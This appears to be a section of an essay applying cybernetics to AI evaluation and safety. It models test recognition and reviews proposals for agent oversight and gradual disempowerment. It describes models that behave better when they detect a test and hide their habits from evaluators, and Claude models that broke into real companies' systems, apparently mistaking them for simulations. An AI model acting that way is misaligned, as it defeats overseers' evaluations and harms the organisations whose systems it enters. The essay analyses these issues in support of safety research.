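The other close resemblance concerns AI models that notice when someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved greatly since then.

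Test recognition matters if it changes what a model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of cases when it thinks the task is real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognizes a fraction r of tests and mistakes a fraction f of real tasks for tests, then

measured misbehavior = m(1 − r)

real misbehavior = m(1 − f).

With m = 10%, r = 80% and f = 10%, the evaluators measure 2% while users experience 9%. If the next version has the same habits but recognizes 95% of tests, it will score 0.5% and look four times as safe.

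Reporting only the 2% leaves out the observer, like explaining a smaller heating bill without mentioning the display the engineer put in the hall. Von Foerster's point holds exactly so far, because the result describes the model and the test together. The evaluators need to know r before they can learn much about m.

But his claim was about every description, including a description of a rock, which doesn't react to being observed. Test recognition depends on a particular ability in the thing observed. Evaluators can reduce its effect by building tests from real conversations, or by suppressing the signals inside a model that represent "this is a test". When Anthropic suppressed such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. If all observation were equally dependent on the observer, there would be no reason to prefer the improved test. Evaluators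 want to know m(1 − f), the rate at which the model misbehaves in real use, and that rate has a definite value whether or not anyone has measured it.

Pask's conversation theory describes model evaluation better than von Foerster's painting does, because the evaluator and the model each form a view of the other. However, Pask's teacher and student were trying to agree, while a model that hides its habits from evaluators has the opposite aim. The problem was different with the Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026, which mistook real systems for simulated ones. If a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, evaluators have to give it tests that it believes are real while keeping those tests separate from real systems.

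### The revival of 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several authors have proposed returning to cybernetics to understand AI. Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, fears that AI could turn people into von Foerster's trivial machines by predicting and steering their choices. The paper's examples are Cambridge Analytica's profiles of Facebook users and COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again.

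The worry is reasonable, but the term "trivial machine" doesn't fit it well. A trivial machine has no memory, but a company that studies years of someone's browsing to predict their next click assumes that the person's history matters, and so treats them as a non-trivial machine that it hopes to figure out.

Koering reports a useful clarification of von Foerster's rule about increasing the number of choices. According to the designer Paul Pangaro, von Foerster wanted a few workable alternatives and disliked the word "options" because it suggested many arbitrary variations. This answers the complaint that 98 useless treatments would satisfy the rule, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are workable. Koering presents the article as a personal position and borrows vocabulary from cybernetics but no method.

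In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluations help to create what they measure, and that models, people and institutions shape one another's values in feedback loops. One piece of evidence is that Google's model PaLM answered differently depending on whether it was asked how important or how unimportant religion was in its life. Johnson's benchmark therefore puts each World Values Survey question to a model in several wordings, averages the results, corrects for the model's bias toward particular answers, and compares the probabilities with those of real populations.

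The comparison measures how poorly a model's answer probabilities stand in for those of a country's people. If the model has a 90% probability of answering yes and 80% of the country's people answer yes, the gap is about 0.06 bits. If the country is evenly split, the gap is about 0.74 bits. The model's answers on whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbors were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

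This result is real, but it comes from survey research and statistics. Cybernetics is only one of many traditions that Johnson draws on, along with quantum mechanics and moral philosophy. The method is also in some tension with the theory, because averaging over wordings treats the effect of any one wording as noise around something stable, while Johnson denies that a model contains fixed answers to be found. Johnson can fairly reply that a stable set of probabilities is not a fixed answer, but this makes the evaluator's role less mysterious than the thesis suggests.

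The most ambitious attempt is *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, from May 2026, which proposes a science of "agent cybernetics". It derives six design principles for AI agents from six results in cybernetics and turns them into specific advice. After a failed test, the software around a coding agent should reject further edits until the agent has written a diagnosis. The software should also restate the original goal every 20 to 50 steps and require a person's approval before any destructive command, such as deleting a directory, however confident the agent is. A simple monitor should watch for signs that an agent is repeating itself, such as a long run of failed edits.

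Engineers could test all of this, but the paper reports no experiments, and cybernetics doesn't provide the numbers. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder lost much of its effect within three steps, which suggests that the interval may be far too long. Other models and tasks may differ, and measuring by how much would require experiments.

The paper also changes the meaning of "second-order", defining a second-order regulator as one that uses another regulator's record to change that regulator's rules. This describes the slow loop in Ashby's homeostat well, but it leaves out von Foerster's observer. On this definition, training a model on human ratings is second-order regulation, because the ratings govern how the model behaves. The paper concludes that work on the reward model, which predicts the ratings, will probably achieve more than equal effort on scaling up the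 agent. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from anything in Ashby or von Foerster.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best use of feedback in AI safety research, though it says little about cybernetics. It argues that people could lose control of their civilization without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces them, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from automation can then influence both laws and public opinion in favor of more automation. Wiener had written of ordinary projects that "the feedback goes through us", and the danger in this case is that the feedback that steers whole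 societies will stop going through people.

Maruyama's rule helps clarify the argument by counting the links in a loop that reverse the direction of change. An even number amplifies the change, and an odd number counteracts it. More automation weakens workers, weaker workers win less regulation, and less regulation allows more automation. The first and third links are reversals, so this loop amplifies the change. But more automation also eliminates jobs, which angers voters. They demand more regulation, which slows automation. Only the last link is a reversal, so this loop counteracts the change.

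The outcome depends on the strength of the two loops. If each unit of automation leads to g further units every time around, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is between 0 and 1. Say the first loop contributes 0.8 and the second subtracts 0.3. Then g is 0.5, and one unit of automation grows to two. If voters lose influence and the second loop subtracts only 0.1, one unit grows to 3.3. If the first loop also strengthens to 1.2, g is 1.1 and the growth has no limit within the model. In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will strengthen the first loop and weaken the second.

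They make a good case about the direction, but it doesn't show that g will pass 1. They note that labor's share of American income stayed around 60% for more than a century, even as electricity and computers arrived. In their view, earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people others to move into, whereas AI may compete at nearly all of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still better at many jobs, workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

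Cybernetics offers a modest method for listing the loops and identifying which quantities to measure. Economists already use similar models, and they would have to supply the measurements. The method doesn't show how to strengthen the second loop, and Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.
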